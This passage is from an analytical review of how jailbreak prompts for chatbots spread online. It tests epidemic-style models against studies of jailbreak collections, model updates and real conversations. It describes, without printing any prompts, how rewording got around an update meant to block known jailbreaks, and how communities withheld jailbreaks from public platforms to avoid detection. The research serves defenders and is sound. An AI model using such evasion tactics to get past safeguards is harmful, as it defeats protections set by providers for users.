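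All these studies measured error on the same data used to fit the models. Mutlu and colleagues and Maleki and Agarwal both write about prediction, but neither group used a model to forecast the rest of a curve from its beginning. *A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection* (2017) came closer to realistic conditions by refitting the SIS and SEIZ models at each step to the tweets posted so far. It rated SEIZ as the better model, but again because its fitting error was smaller.

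Some work from 2026 does test models on data held back from fitting, but the models are not compartmental. In *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality*, Koong and Karniadakis (2026) trained a neural network to follow a growth equation learned from the data. They tested it on how likes, replies and reposts accumulated over 24 hours, in a study of 348 posts on X. The network reproduced 64% of the held-out curves to within a mean squared error of 0.01, a typical miss of about a tenth of the scale. The best of nine standard models reproduced 44%. However, the network achieved this with the day divided into four segments and observed values supplied along the way. When it had to cover the whole day at once, it did not reproduce the held-out curves accurately. The 64% is therefore weak evidence of how well the network could forecast a day's activity from its first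 few hours.

*Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) uses a more relevant test. It uses only the early activity around a claim to forecast how far discussion of it will grow, scores the forecasts on claims that were not used to fit the models, and compares them with a baseline that uses only the amount of early activity. A SEIZ model of jailbreaks should be tested in the same way.

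### What a count of posts leaves open

The main objection to these fits is that the data contain only posts. Modellers infer everything about the delayed and silent classes from the shape of the posting curve, and very different audiences can produce the same curve.

Suppose 1,000 people have posted a jailbreak. If one viewer in ten posts it, 10,000 people have seen it, but if only one in a hundred does, 100,000 have. The number of posters can follow the same early curve in both cases. A poster who reaches five new people a day, one in ten of whom posts, recruits half a new poster a day on average, and so does a poster who reaches fifty, one in a hundred of whom posts.

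The two posting curves can match from beginning to end, even as the jailbreak runs out of new viewers. This happens if the smaller audience belongs to a population of 50,000 and the larger one to a population of 500,000, because a fifth of each population has then seen the jailbreak by the time 1,000 people have posted it. Population size is one of the values that Jin and colleagues did not know and had to fit. The difference in audience size is serious for a forecast of misuse, because the larger audience has ten times as many people who could try the jailbreak without posting about it.

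Delayed adopters are easier to infer than people who stay silent, because they eventually post, but their numbers are still hard to estimate. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) shows that the delay rate and the recovery rate in the SEIR model can swap values without changing the curve of infectious people. For example, a population of 100,000 in which people wait an average of ten days and then post for five can have the same number of active posters every day as a population of 50,000 in which people wait five days and post for ten. R₀ is the same in both, but twice as many people adopt in the larger population.

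These examples assume perfect data. Mathematicians call a model structurally identifiable if complete, noise-free observations would determine its parameters. According to *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025), the SEIR model is not structurally identifiable when only new infections are observed, unless the starting conditions are known. For a new jailbreak, researchers may know the date of the first post, but the starting conditions also include the number of people who might take an interest, which nobody knows.

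*Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (2026) notes that models often lose identifiability once they allow for incomplete reporting. Records of jailbreaks are certainly incomplete, since outsiders can't see posts on private chat servers.

People who have no further influence on the spread are the hardest to count. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) analysed 255 versions of SIR and SEIR models. In theory, the data determined the number of exposed people in about two thirds of the SEIR versions, but almost never the number of recovered people, unless someone had measured it directly. Silent viewers who influence nobody pose the same problem. The SEIZ model can estimate their number only because of its least believable assumption, that they recruit others to silence.

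### Measuring the silent audience

A modeller can reply that researchers can learn about the hidden classes from surveys and from the view counts that platforms publish. If the posts of those 1,000 people had 80,000 views, at most 80,000 people saw them on that platform, so at least one viewer in eighty posted. That rules out a share of one in a hundred. If some people viewed the posts more than once, the true share would be higher. The limit doesn't cover people who saw a screenshot on another site.

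View counts can also reveal errors that posts would not. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) compared a simulation of X with the actual view counts of 18,884 tweets held back for testing. The simulation came fairly close on average engagement, such as likes and replies, and on the share of views that went to tweets from less credible sources (22% simulated, 21% observed). But it spread views far too evenly, giving the most-viewed tenth of tweets 82.5% of all views when they actually received 98.1%.

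Without view counts, modellers have to guess how many posts each user saw. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, studied retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They based their estimate on each user's earlier retweets, plus a baseline number of posts that everyone saw. This baseline varied more from month to month than any of the model's other five parameters. In every month except March 2020, when COVID-19 broke out in Italy, the model described engagement better than repeating the previous month's figures did.

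Surveys could more directly measure the share of viewers who post. Among 1,000 people who had seen a jailbreak, about 100 would say they had posted it if the share was one in ten, and about 10 if it was one in a hundred. But those people would be hard to find. If one chatbot user in 500 had seen a particular jailbreak, a survey as large as Grosse and Ebert's would reach about two of them on average. Recruiting from the forums where the jailbreak appeared would reach more, but regular members there probably post more than casual visitors do, which would make the share look too high.

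### When one exposure is not enough

In all the models so far, a single contact can start someone on the way to adoption. In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that many kinds of behaviour spread instead by complex contagion, in which people adopt only after several others have done so. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) associates this with behaviour that is risky, costly and new, and stresses that the influence must come from different people. The ρ term in the SEIZ model sets a weaker condition, because one adopter can supply all the contacts.

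The curve changes too. Suppose that people need to meet two different adopters within a short time. If adopters are rare and everyone mixes evenly, the chance of this is roughly proportional to the square of their share of the population. With κ as the rate of such double contacts, the equation for adopters becomes:

dI/dt = κS(I/N)² − γI

When I is small, the squared term is much smaller than the loss term, so adoption that starts with a few people always dies out, however large κ is. If κ is 2 a day, γ is 0.2, and everyone else is still susceptible, adoption grows only once about 11% of the population has adopted. The SIR model has no such critical mass, so even a single case can start an outbreak if R₀ is above 1.

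Above the critical mass, the curve starts slowly and then steepens. This is easiest to see if nobody ever stops. In this complex contagion, the number of new adopters per existing adopter rises until half the population has adopted, whereas in a simple contagion it falls from the start. New adoptions peak when two thirds of the population has adopted, compared with half in a simple contagion.

Real networks don't mix evenly, so a small group can reach the critical mass on its own if its members see one another's posts. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) explains that long ties, the links between otherwise distant groups, speed up a simple contagion because one exposure is enough to start it in a new group. A complex contagion usually needs several links between the groups, and may never cross if there is only one. Researchers still disagree about how far this holds, and *What shifts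 threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025) cites later work in which long ties also speed up complex contagions when the number of exposures that people need is not strict.

Reposting a jailbreak takes a second and probably works like a simple contagion. Digg users who saw several people vote for a story were hardly more likely to vote for it than those who saw one person do so. Trying a jailbreak takes more effort and risks losing an account, so people may wait until several others report that it works. If so, a jailbreak could circulate widely for weeks before many people tried it, and a model fitted to the posts would miss the later surge in use.

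An AI company could look for complex contagion in its own records. One possible sign is a rise, during the first weeks, in the number of new users of a jailbreak per existing user. But the same rise would appear if a platform's algorithm had started recommending posts about the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak had reached the news.

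## How jailbreak prompts spread in 2023

The fullest record of how jailbreaks first spread is *Do Anything Now*, which covers roughly ChatGPT's first year. Xinyue Shen and four colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks and found 803 accounts that had posted at least one. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that host prompts, and two existing datasets.

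The record is now dated. On FlowGPT, the website with the most jailbreaks, 90% were for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. But the record shows the text of most jailbreaks, when and where they were posted, and usually which account posted them. This is enough to check several assumptions of the contagion models. *PrompTrend*, a smaller collection from early 2025, has 198 items and no curves showing how they spread.

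Shen and colleagues mostly relied on users to identify jailbreaks. They extracted prompts from posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" and reviewed them by hand. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. Because the collection has no view counts, it gives some detail about the people who spread jailbreaks but very little about their audience.

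### Most accounts posted once

Of the 803 accounts, 632 (79%) posted only one jailbreak. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine jailbreaks each on average. The busiest account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

The SIR model gives every spreader the same chance of stopping each day, which doesn't fit these accounts. If every account had a 79% chance of stopping after each jailbreak, only one or two of the 803 would have posted five or more. The 28 long-running accounts make up 3.5% of the total but posted about 18% of the jailbreaks, so a model needs at least two kinds of spreader.

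These figures count different jailbreaks from the same account, but the models describe how long someone keeps sharing one item, which the record doesn't show directly. Since posts stay up after their authors lose interest, the recovery rate γ would also have to reflect how long a post stays visible.

The record also provides little evidence of stifling, in which people stop spreading a rumour because their audience already knows it. Someone who posts only once doesn't make a second attempt that could show them others already know. Replies could still discourage people from sharing, but *Do Anything Now* reports that comments under these posts often discussed whether the jailbreak worked. Someone told that a jailbreak no longer works could stop sharing it even if nobody else had seen it before.

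### Small families and large ones

Shen and colleagues grouped similar texts into prompt families to follow a jailbreak as people altered it. They based similarity on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked every pair with a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an algorithm then divided the network into 131 densely connected groups.

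| | Small families | Large families |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in the family | Fewer than nine | Nine or more |
| Share of all families | 91% | 9% |
| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts | 2 | 24 |
| Average days from first to last post | 42 | 208 |

Some of this contrast follows from how the groups are defined. A family with more posts will usually involve more accounts and have a longer gap between its first and last posts. If people posted on random days throughout a year, two posts would be four months apart on average, and ten posts would span almost ten months. The 208 days are therefore weak evidence that large families held people's interest for longer.

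Even the large families spread slowly, averaging 24 accounts in 208 days, or about one new account every nine days. The SEIZ model that Jin and colleagues fitted to Twitter data had ten unknown parameters, and fitting that many to the arrival of 24 accounts would be close to meaningless.

We can still roughly estimate how many new posters each poster recruited. If each recruits R others on average, and R is below 1, a chain that begins with one person ends with an average of 1/(1 − R) posters. The averages in the table imply roughly 530 accounts across all the families, even with accounts that posted in two families counted twice. Since 803 accounts posted jailbreaks, more than 200 must have posted only texts that belonged to no family. Treating each of those accounts as a chain of one, and each family as a single chain, gives about 400 chains with an average of two posters each, so R is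 about 0.5.

This estimate is probably too low, because the collection misses posts on other sites and servers, and a missing post can make one chain look like two. But it fits the finding that most jailbreaks barely spread. Rumour models in which spreaders can lose interest on their own, such as Nekovee and colleagues', allow for such limited spread, while in Daley and Kendall's model almost any rumour spreads widely.

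The large families are harder to explain. If every jailbreak had an R of 0.5 and the number of people each poster recruited varied only by chance, about one chain in 3,000 would reach 24 posters. The record has about a dozen families that average 24 posters. Either some jailbreaks were much more contagious than others, or a few posters recruited far more people than others did, or the families combine several chains that began separately.

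*Do Anything Now* suggests that effective jailbreaks spread further because people share what works. Its tests modestly support this. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, jailbreaks from the 11 largest families succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, against 64.4% for a sample from the other families. Of the jailbreaks from the large families, 27% worked more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the others sampled. This advantage seems small beside a twelvefold difference in the number of accounts.

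An early start may have mattered as much. Eight of the 11 largest families had appeared by 11 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release. These families had more time to accumulate variants, and they appeared while public interest in the subject was still high.

### From one platform to another

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first. The family of prompts that Shen and colleagues call "Basic", which includes the original DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompt, appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after their family first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

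A model with even mixing can't produce such a lag, because it treats all users as one crowd. Modellers can give each platform its own population and add a small rate at which people carry a jailbreak from one to another. The lag then depends on how many copies are already circulating. If each post has a 1% chance per day of prompting someone to copy it to a website, the first copy will take 100 days on average to appear there when there is one post, but only about ten days when there are ten. A short lag could therefore mean that two platforms share many users, or just that the jailbreak was already popular.

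The true lag may be longer than the measured one, because six Discord servers are a small sample and some jailbreak families may have begun earlier than the record suggests. The crossing may also have had little to do with contagion between users, since one person could read the forums and copy the prompts to a website that collects jailbreaks.

The "Anarchy" family of jailbreak prompts spread between platforms unusually slowly. It first appeared on Discord in April 2023, and took 109 days to reach a website and 142 to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found users explicitly asking others not to post these jailbreaks on public platforms, to avoid detection.

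None of the basic models has a class for these enthusiasts, who share with one group and deliberately withhold from another. They are neither silent viewers nor sceptics. The SEIR model could imitate the lag with a long delay, but it assumes that delayed adopters wait independently, whereas these users were following a shared request. Someone watching only Reddit would have seen nothing for almost five months, and might then have mistaken the first post for the start of the outbreak.

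According to its recorded dates, the "Anarchy" family reached Reddit in late August, and its last new version appeared about two and a half weeks later, on 9 September. Its users would have feared that new versions would stop soon after it reached Reddit, but the timing of one family could easily be a coincidence.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks each month, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%. *Do Anything Now* attributes this change to sites such as FlowGPT, where users could package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-to-use service, while people increasingly used forums to advertise it. A jailbreak can then reach users without passing from poster to poster, because they can find the service by searching.

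The shift may also reflect a change in what people were posting. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) relabelled a larger set of prompts from the same collection. Of the 2,674 marked as jailbreaks, it excluded 1,036 because they were role-play scenarios, often long stories designed to produce explicit content, that nobody could reuse for other requests. All 1,036 came from FlowGPT. Only about a third of the 2,674 were reusable jailbreaks. Much of the apparent move to websites could therefore reflect growing interest in explicit fiction, which may spread among different people and for different reasons than reusable jailbreaks do.

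It is unclear whether prompt websites like FlowGPT kept their lead, because *PrompTrend*'s 2025 collection doesn't list them separately. Discord was its largest source, while 31% of the items came from Reddit and 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub.

### How many viewers passed a jailbreak on?

r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum dedicated to sharing jailbreaks, had about 13,500 members. Shen and colleagues extracted 225 jailbreaks from it, which 183 accounts had posted. If the members were the people exposed, 1.4% of them posted a jailbreak and the other 98.6% were in the class of people who are exposed but do not spread.

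That share is hardly comparable to the similar 1.3% of Digg users who voted for a story after one person they followed had done so, because the Digg figure is for a single story and the Reddit figure covers anyone who posted any jailbreak over about ten months. The share for a single jailbreak would be much lower. Even if all 24 accounts behind an average large jailbreak family had posted it in this forum, and every member had seen the posts, only 0.18% of viewers would have passed it on.

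Membership is also a poor measure of exposure. When Reddit stopped displaying it, Social Media Today reported the company's explanation that "Member counts don't tell the whole story", because people can usually post and comment without joining. Many more can read without joining, and some members may have joined after a news story and never come back. If only half the members saw any jailbreaks, the posting share doubles to 2.7%. If all the members saw them, along with five non-members for each member, it falls to 0.2%.

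The numerator is also uncertain. The forum had 1,602 posts, and the researchers extracted prompts only from those in a standard format, so the 183 might exclude people who shared a jailbreak in a comment or as a screenshot.

The share of members who post jailbreaks depends heavily on which audience is counted. The larger r/ChatGPT forum had 2.3 million members, of whom 147 posted jailbreaks that the researchers collected. That is about one in 16,000, a share more than 200 times smaller than in r/ChatGPTJailbreak. People in the specialist forum were surely keener to share jailbreaks, but most members of the general one had probably never seen a jailbreak there. We can't tell from member counts how much each of these factors explains the difference.

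In the rumour models, the size of the audience also depends on who can make a spreader stop, so even an accurate share would not be enough to determine it.

### A model update as a shock

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. To see how it affected existing jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families and 129 from the rest on three dated versions of the model. They used 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked each question five times. The table gives success rates.

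| Version | Question alone | Large families, average | Large families, best | Other families, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The June version changed almost nothing, so a new version does not always stop old jailbreaks from working. On the November version, 71% of the 55 jailbreaks from large families had success rates below 10%. The model answered 42% of the questions when the researchers simply asked them, but only 10% when they added a typical jailbreak. It also refused to say what 1 + 1 was when the question came with one of these prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the user was asking for.

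In the SIR model, people recover one at a time. But an update like this one acts on the jailbreak itself, so it affects, on the same day, everyone who uses that version of the AI model, whether they have just discovered the jailbreak, have shared it for months or have not yet seen it.

The equations can include the update by letting the contact rate β change on that date. The average success rate fell to 15% of its previous value, so if people share a jailbreak in proportion to how often it works, β falls to 15% as well. If β was 0.4 a day and γ was 0.2, R₀ drops from 2 to 0.3. Early in the outbreak, the number of spreaders would switch from growing by 20% a day to shrinking by 14% a day, halving in about five days. If people stopped sharing as soon as the jailbreak failed, the number would drop to nearly zero at once, which no constant γ can reproduce.

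Without an update, the number of spreaders in this example would start to fall only after half the population had caught the jailbreak. A modeller who fitted the ordinary SIR equations to the whole curve would therefore misread the sudden decline as a sign that there were no new people left to catch it. The fitted population would be too small, and the forecast for the next jailbreak would be too low. A model that includes the date of the update could describe the past curve better, but a forecaster would have to guess the date of the next update.

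OpenAI kept the June version available to developers until 13 June 2024, and dropped a plan to switch applications to the new version automatically in December. Anyone who could choose the older model could therefore keep using the old jailbreaks for another seven months.

The posting dates don't show an abrupt change at the November update either. Six of the 11 largest families had stopped appearing before the update, and the other five appeared at least once after it. *Do Anything Now* tentatively attributes the end of the "Basic" family to patching, but that family last appeared on 11 October, nearly four weeks before the update, so the update can't have been the cause. OpenAI may have made smaller changes to ChatGPT earlier, but boredom or competition from newer families would also explain the disappearance. The Reddit data end on 30 November, which leaves little more than three weeks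 to look for an effect there.

The update clearly stopped most of the tested jailbreaks from working on one version of the model. It is much less certain that it also stopped people from posting them. Some people may not have known that the jailbreaks had stopped working, and some may have posted them for use on other models.

### Rewording and escape

The safeguard was easy to get around. When Shen and colleagues reworded the failed jailbreaks, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Improving on the original usually took fewer than ten attempts. The update therefore blocked particular wordings more than the ideas behind them.

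People reword what they copy. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues studied thousands of messages that Facebook users had copied and pasted into their status updates between 2009 and 2011. People copied one version of a message about health care more than 470,000 times, but 11% of all copies of the message introduced a change. At that rate, only 31% of copies would still match the original after ten rounds of copying.

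In the Facebook data, the rate at which a message changed made no overall difference to how widely it spread. That rate could be decisive for a jailbreak, because a company may block one wording and miss another. Some epidemiological models account for the same problem in evolving viruses.

*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model with two strains, which can stand for two versions of a piece of information. Each strain has its own chance of passing from one person to a contact. After someone receives strain 1, it has a fixed probability of turning into strain 2 before that person passes it on. Strain 2 can also change back. In their simulations, ordinary single-strain models could correctly predict the threshold and final size of an outbreak, but were badly wrong about the chance that one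 would occur.

For a jailbreak, strain 1 could be a text that the company has blocked and strain 2 a reworded version that works again. Suppose each person who posts the blocked version recruits 0.3 others on average, as in the example above, each person who posts the reworded version recruits two, and 11% of new posters reword the jailbreak successfully. The 11% is a high estimate, since most edits would not help. The blocked jailbreak would certainly die out without rewording, but with rewording, each person still posting it has about a 3.5% chance of starting a new outbreak. If 20 people are still posting it, the chance that at least one of them starts an outbreak is about 50%.

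An update should therefore work better against a jailbreak that few people know. This gives a company a reason to find jailbreaks early.

### What counts as one jailbreak

Rewording also makes it unclear what a modeller should count. If each distinct text is a separate item, most of the 1,405 jailbreaks had only one recorded poster, and hardly anything appears to have spread. If each family is an item, each poster recruited perhaps half a new poster on average. If the item is the general idea of asking a chatbot to play a character without rules, it had hundreds of posters and was still circulating at the end of the year. The same posts therefore give very different values of R, depending on what is counted.

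The similarity threshold of 0.5 affects the results in the same way. Shen and colleagues chose it after looking at the distribution of similarity scores, and it kept fewer than one in 200 of all possible links between jailbreaks. A stricter threshold would have split some families into smaller ones that had fewer accounts and lasted less time. A looser one would have merged families and probably made jailbreaks look more contagious.

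Similarity also does not prove that one person copied another. Adamic and colleagues had much better evidence, because they could check whether a user's friends had posted the same message earlier. Even so, they found messages that people had independently altered in identical ways, such as by adding the same birthplace. Two people who ask a chatbot to play a similar character may also write similar prompts independently, and these would be miscounted as spread in a search for families.

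The Facebook study offers another possible explanation for the large families. The popularity of different versions closely followed a Yule process, in which every existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one and a fixed share of new copies contain a change. In such a process, early versions tend to stay ahead because they already have more copies, and a few become enormously popular even though none is better than the rest. Jailbreaks may have spread in a similar way, since many of the largest families were among the earliest.

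### Simulated users on JailbreakChat

The posts in this record rarely show daily changes in interest in a single jailbreak. Votes on JailbreakChat, a website that published jailbreaks from early 2023, come closer to showing them. Users submitted jailbreaks, which the site added after a brief check. Anyone who logged in could vote a jailbreak up or down and change the vote later. The site ranked jailbreaks by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

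Piet and colleagues wanted to know whether software that detects jailbreaks gets worse as jailbreaks change. They recovered 188 snapshots of the site from the Internet Archive, dated between 26 February and 27 December 2023, and kept 76 jailbreaks that people could combine with any request. They needed a realistic stream of attacks over time but had no access to the prompts people were sending to chatbots, so they used the votes to simulate that stream.

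The simulation has two types of user. Novices want something that works and choose among well-known jailbreaks. Experienced users follow the latest discussions and choose whatever is gaining votes. If vᵢ is the net vote count of jailbreak i on a given day, each type gives it a weight wᵢ:

- Novices: wᵢ = vᵢ if vᵢ is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- Experienced users: wᵢ = dvᵢ/dt, the rate at which the jailbreak is gaining net votes, if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

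With m jailbreaks on the site, the chance that a user picks jailbreak i is its share of the total weight:

P(i) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 jailbreak uses by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day of the period, with an even chance each time that the user was a novice or an experienced one. If an older jailbreak has 900 net votes and gains one a day, while a newer one has 100 and gains nine, a novice picks the older one 90% of the time and an experienced user picks the newer one 90% of the time.

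The rules are plausible assumptions. The record of posts suggests a division between occasional and committed users, but nobody measured how novices choose, whether half of all users are experienced, or whether someone is nine times as likely to use a jailbreak with nine times as many votes. Since the site put the most popular jailbreaks at the top, novices might well have taken the first one almost every time.

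The two types also differ from spreaders and stiflers because nothing they do affects anyone else. A simulated user picks a jailbreak based on votes but does not vote for it, post it or show it to a friend, so the simulation has no contagion of its own. It also produces ten uses every day, so it can show one jailbreak replacing another but not whether jailbreaking as a whole was becoming more common.

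Piet and colleagues' main conclusion is that jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining on its own labels. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. But more than three quarters of the jailbreaks in their data come from a simulation in which novices choose jailbreaks by total votes. Vote totals build up over months, so these novices keep returning to old, popular jailbreaks. If real users dropped them faster than the simulated novices do, real attacks would change faster too.

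### The missing rise

The benchmark is also difficult to fit a contagion model to because it omits each jailbreak's growth phase. Piet and colleagues treated the day on which a jailbreak received the most net votes as the moment it became known, and ignored all earlier votes. This was a reasonable way to date an attack's arrival, but a modeller needs data from the growth phase to estimate how fast a jailbreak spreads from person to person.

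On a symmetrical S-shaped curve, half of all the votes come before the busiest day. A modeller who has data only from the second half sees a decline in daily votes, which a fading burst of publicity would also produce.

Gaps in the archive make the timing even less precise. Some days have several snapshots and others have none, and the researchers drew a straight line between consecutive snapshots. If a jailbreak gained 100 votes in one day during a ten-day gap, the data show ten votes a day for ten days. This especially distorts the choices of the experienced users, who respond to the rate of change.

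A modeller could use the archived snapshots, which still contain the earlier votes, with upvotes and downvotes listed separately. For jailbreaks that appeared after the snapshots began, this would show how quickly support grew at the start. The modeller could also fit a curve to the first weeks of votes and test how well it forecasts the later ones.

Even rapid early growth would not prove that people were passing jailbreaks to one another. On a site that ranks by votes, a jailbreak with more votes moves up the page, where more visitors see it and it gains votes faster. This can produce the same curve as contagion even if no visitor tells anyone about the site. One possible test is to check whether jailbreaks gain votes faster just after overtaking a rival. Their number of supporters has barely changed at that point, so a sudden increase in the rate is probably due to the ranking. With only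 76 jailbreaks and irregular snapshots, though, the effect would have to be large to be visible.

The votes might be more useful for studying the November update, because the snapshots continue for seven weeks after it. If upvotes for many jailbreaks stopped in the same week and downvotes rose, the update would be a likely cause.

Downvotes are also the closest these records come to a count of sceptics, which researchers using the SEIZ model otherwise have to infer from the posting curve. But users downvoted jailbreaks that failed, so a downvote often came from someone who had tried the prompt, whereas a sceptic in the Twitter models sees a post and does nothing. A net total doesn't show how many downvotes there were, because ten upvotes and no downvotes give the same number as 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

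Fitting a model to the votes could not show how many people saw a jailbreak, because the same vote curve is compatible with very different numbers of people who saw it but didn't vote. The fit also wouldn't cover the whole outbreak. If JailbreakChat was typical of the websites in *Do Anything Now*, a jailbreak reached it about three weeks after appearing on Reddit or Discord, and the first voters may already have seen it on those platforms.

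The votes also leave out anyone who copied a jailbreak without logging in. They matter more for forecasting misuse than people who vote but never try a jailbreak. Only records of what people typed into chatbots, such as the conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), could show what these visitors did next.

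## Attempts and successes in chatbot conversations

Aldan Creo and two colleagues combined six public collections of chatbot conversations for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. Nearly nine in ten of the 2,224,629 conversations came from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of general chatbot use. The rest included attacks on chatbots at the DEF CON hacker conference and conversations from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged people to post their wildest exchanges with ChatGPT.

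The researchers used software to score the user's messages and the chatbot's answers for toxicity, then sorted conversations by whether each passed a threshold of 0.5. They did not search for known jailbreaks.

| User's messages | Chatbot's answers | Class | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | Successful jailbreak | 36,288 |
| Toxic | Not toxic | Failed jailbreak | 73,941 |
| Not toxic | Either | Normal | 2,114,400 |

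By this count, about 5% of conversations contained an attempt, and a third of the attempts succeeded.

### What toxicity scores miss

Creo and colleagues ignored intent because it is hard to measure in real conversations. But a toxicity score mostly reflects how offensive a text is. If a user politely asks for instructions for a weapon and gets them, the conversation is classed as normal. If a user swears at the chatbot over a wrong answer and receives an apology, it counts as a failed jailbreak. If a user asks for an obscene story and the chatbot writes it, it counts as a successful jailbreak, even if no safeguard had to be bypassed.

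The normal class is so large that if 1% of its conversations were polite jailbreaks, about 21,000 would have been missed, compared with 36,000 recorded successes. The totals also mix people with very different aims, so the one-in-three success rate does not describe any particular group.

The paper's main finding is that jailbreak attempts are no more complex than ordinary conversations. Of 36 comparisons of features such as length, vocabulary and readability, only three showed more than a negligible difference. If this is right, many people can write their own attempts without having seen anyone else's, which would weaken the link between exposure and use. The toxicity classes make this hard to judge, because insults are simple to write. If many of the recorded attempts are just insults, their simplicity is poor evidence about jailbreaks.

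### Fewer toxic answers after June 2023

Only WildChat has dated conversations over a long enough period to show a trend. Its operators gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for permission to share the conversations. In June 2023 the models' answers became less toxic and stayed that way, while the toxicity of users' messages remained roughly level. Creo and colleagues attribute the change to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

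The researchers measured the change in toxicity with Cliff's delta, which compares every text from one period with every text from another. It is the share of pairs in which the later text is more toxic, minus the share in which the earlier one is. For answers in June it was −0.217, so, ties aside, the later answer was less toxic in about 61% of pairs. For users' messages the average was only −0.04, but the standard deviation was 0.18, so in some months their toxicity probably shifted by nearly as much as that of the answers did in June. The researchers also sampled the three classes equally where the data allowed, so the fall in ordinary traffic may have been larger or smaller.

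The main evidence that the updates caused the fall is its timing. When Shen and colleagues tested popular jailbreaks on dated versions of GPT-3.5, the success rate barely changed with the June version and fell sharply only with the November version. WildChat shows no comparable fall in November, although its operators may not have switched to that version. The two June results are compatible if most toxic conversations contained no known jailbreak. The June update could have made the models more restrained with abusive users while leaving them just as vulnerable to jailbreaks.

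The amount of successful misuse can change while the number of attempts stays the same, because successes equal attempts times the success rate. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a week and 30% succeed. If an update halves the success rate, successes immediately fall from 300 to 150 a week, even though people are trying as often as before. A modeller who fitted a contagion model to the successes would mistake this drop for people giving up.

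Attempts can also rise because safeguards have improved. Someone who keeps trying until a jailbreak works makes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. If p falls from one in two to one in ten, the same number of equally persistent people make five times as many attempts.

### Who is in WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger version of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users were most like the heaviest Copilot users, probably because they reached the service through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Text generation also rose from 23% of WildChat tasks to 55% by September 2024. Such a shift could change how often answers are toxic even if the model stayed the same.

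Starting in September 2024, the data contain huge spikes of near-identical prompts that look automated. These don't affect the result for June 2023, but anyone extending the trend to newer models would have to remove them.

WildChat is also a poor record of how many people try something. After filtering, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million internet addresses, or about 1.4 per address. An address only roughly identifies a person, so a thousand attempts by one user could be hard to distinguish from single attempts by a thousand users. In the Copilot data, where they could follow people more reliably, individual habits barely changed, and most of the change in overall use came from newcomers. If jailbreaking is similar, a rise in attempts after a release would come mainly from new people, which is at least the kind of growth that contagion models describe.

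### Testing what people shared

*PrompTrend* starts with jailbreaks that people had already posted. Tarek Gasmi and three colleagues collected them between January and May 2025 and tested 198 distinct techniques, each in 71 reworded or reformatted versions, on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All nine models have since been superseded.

Overall, 2.0% of the tests produced clearly harmful output and 52.9% ended in refusal. Another 44.9% were "neutral", meaning the model complied partly or ambiguously. If one in ten of those neutral answers was useful, the success rate would be 6.5%.

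| Source | Techniques | All models | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Discord's lead came entirely from the Claude models. On OpenAI's models, the four sources were almost level, with GitHub slightly ahead. Success varied more by target model than by source, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

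Gasmi and colleagues describe the 43% of techniques from Discord as "first-seen" there, but some may have begun elsewhere. Their data are a snapshot, and they left tracking jailbreaks between platforms for future work. They also removed near-duplicates, which a study of spread would need, reducing 312 usable items to 198.

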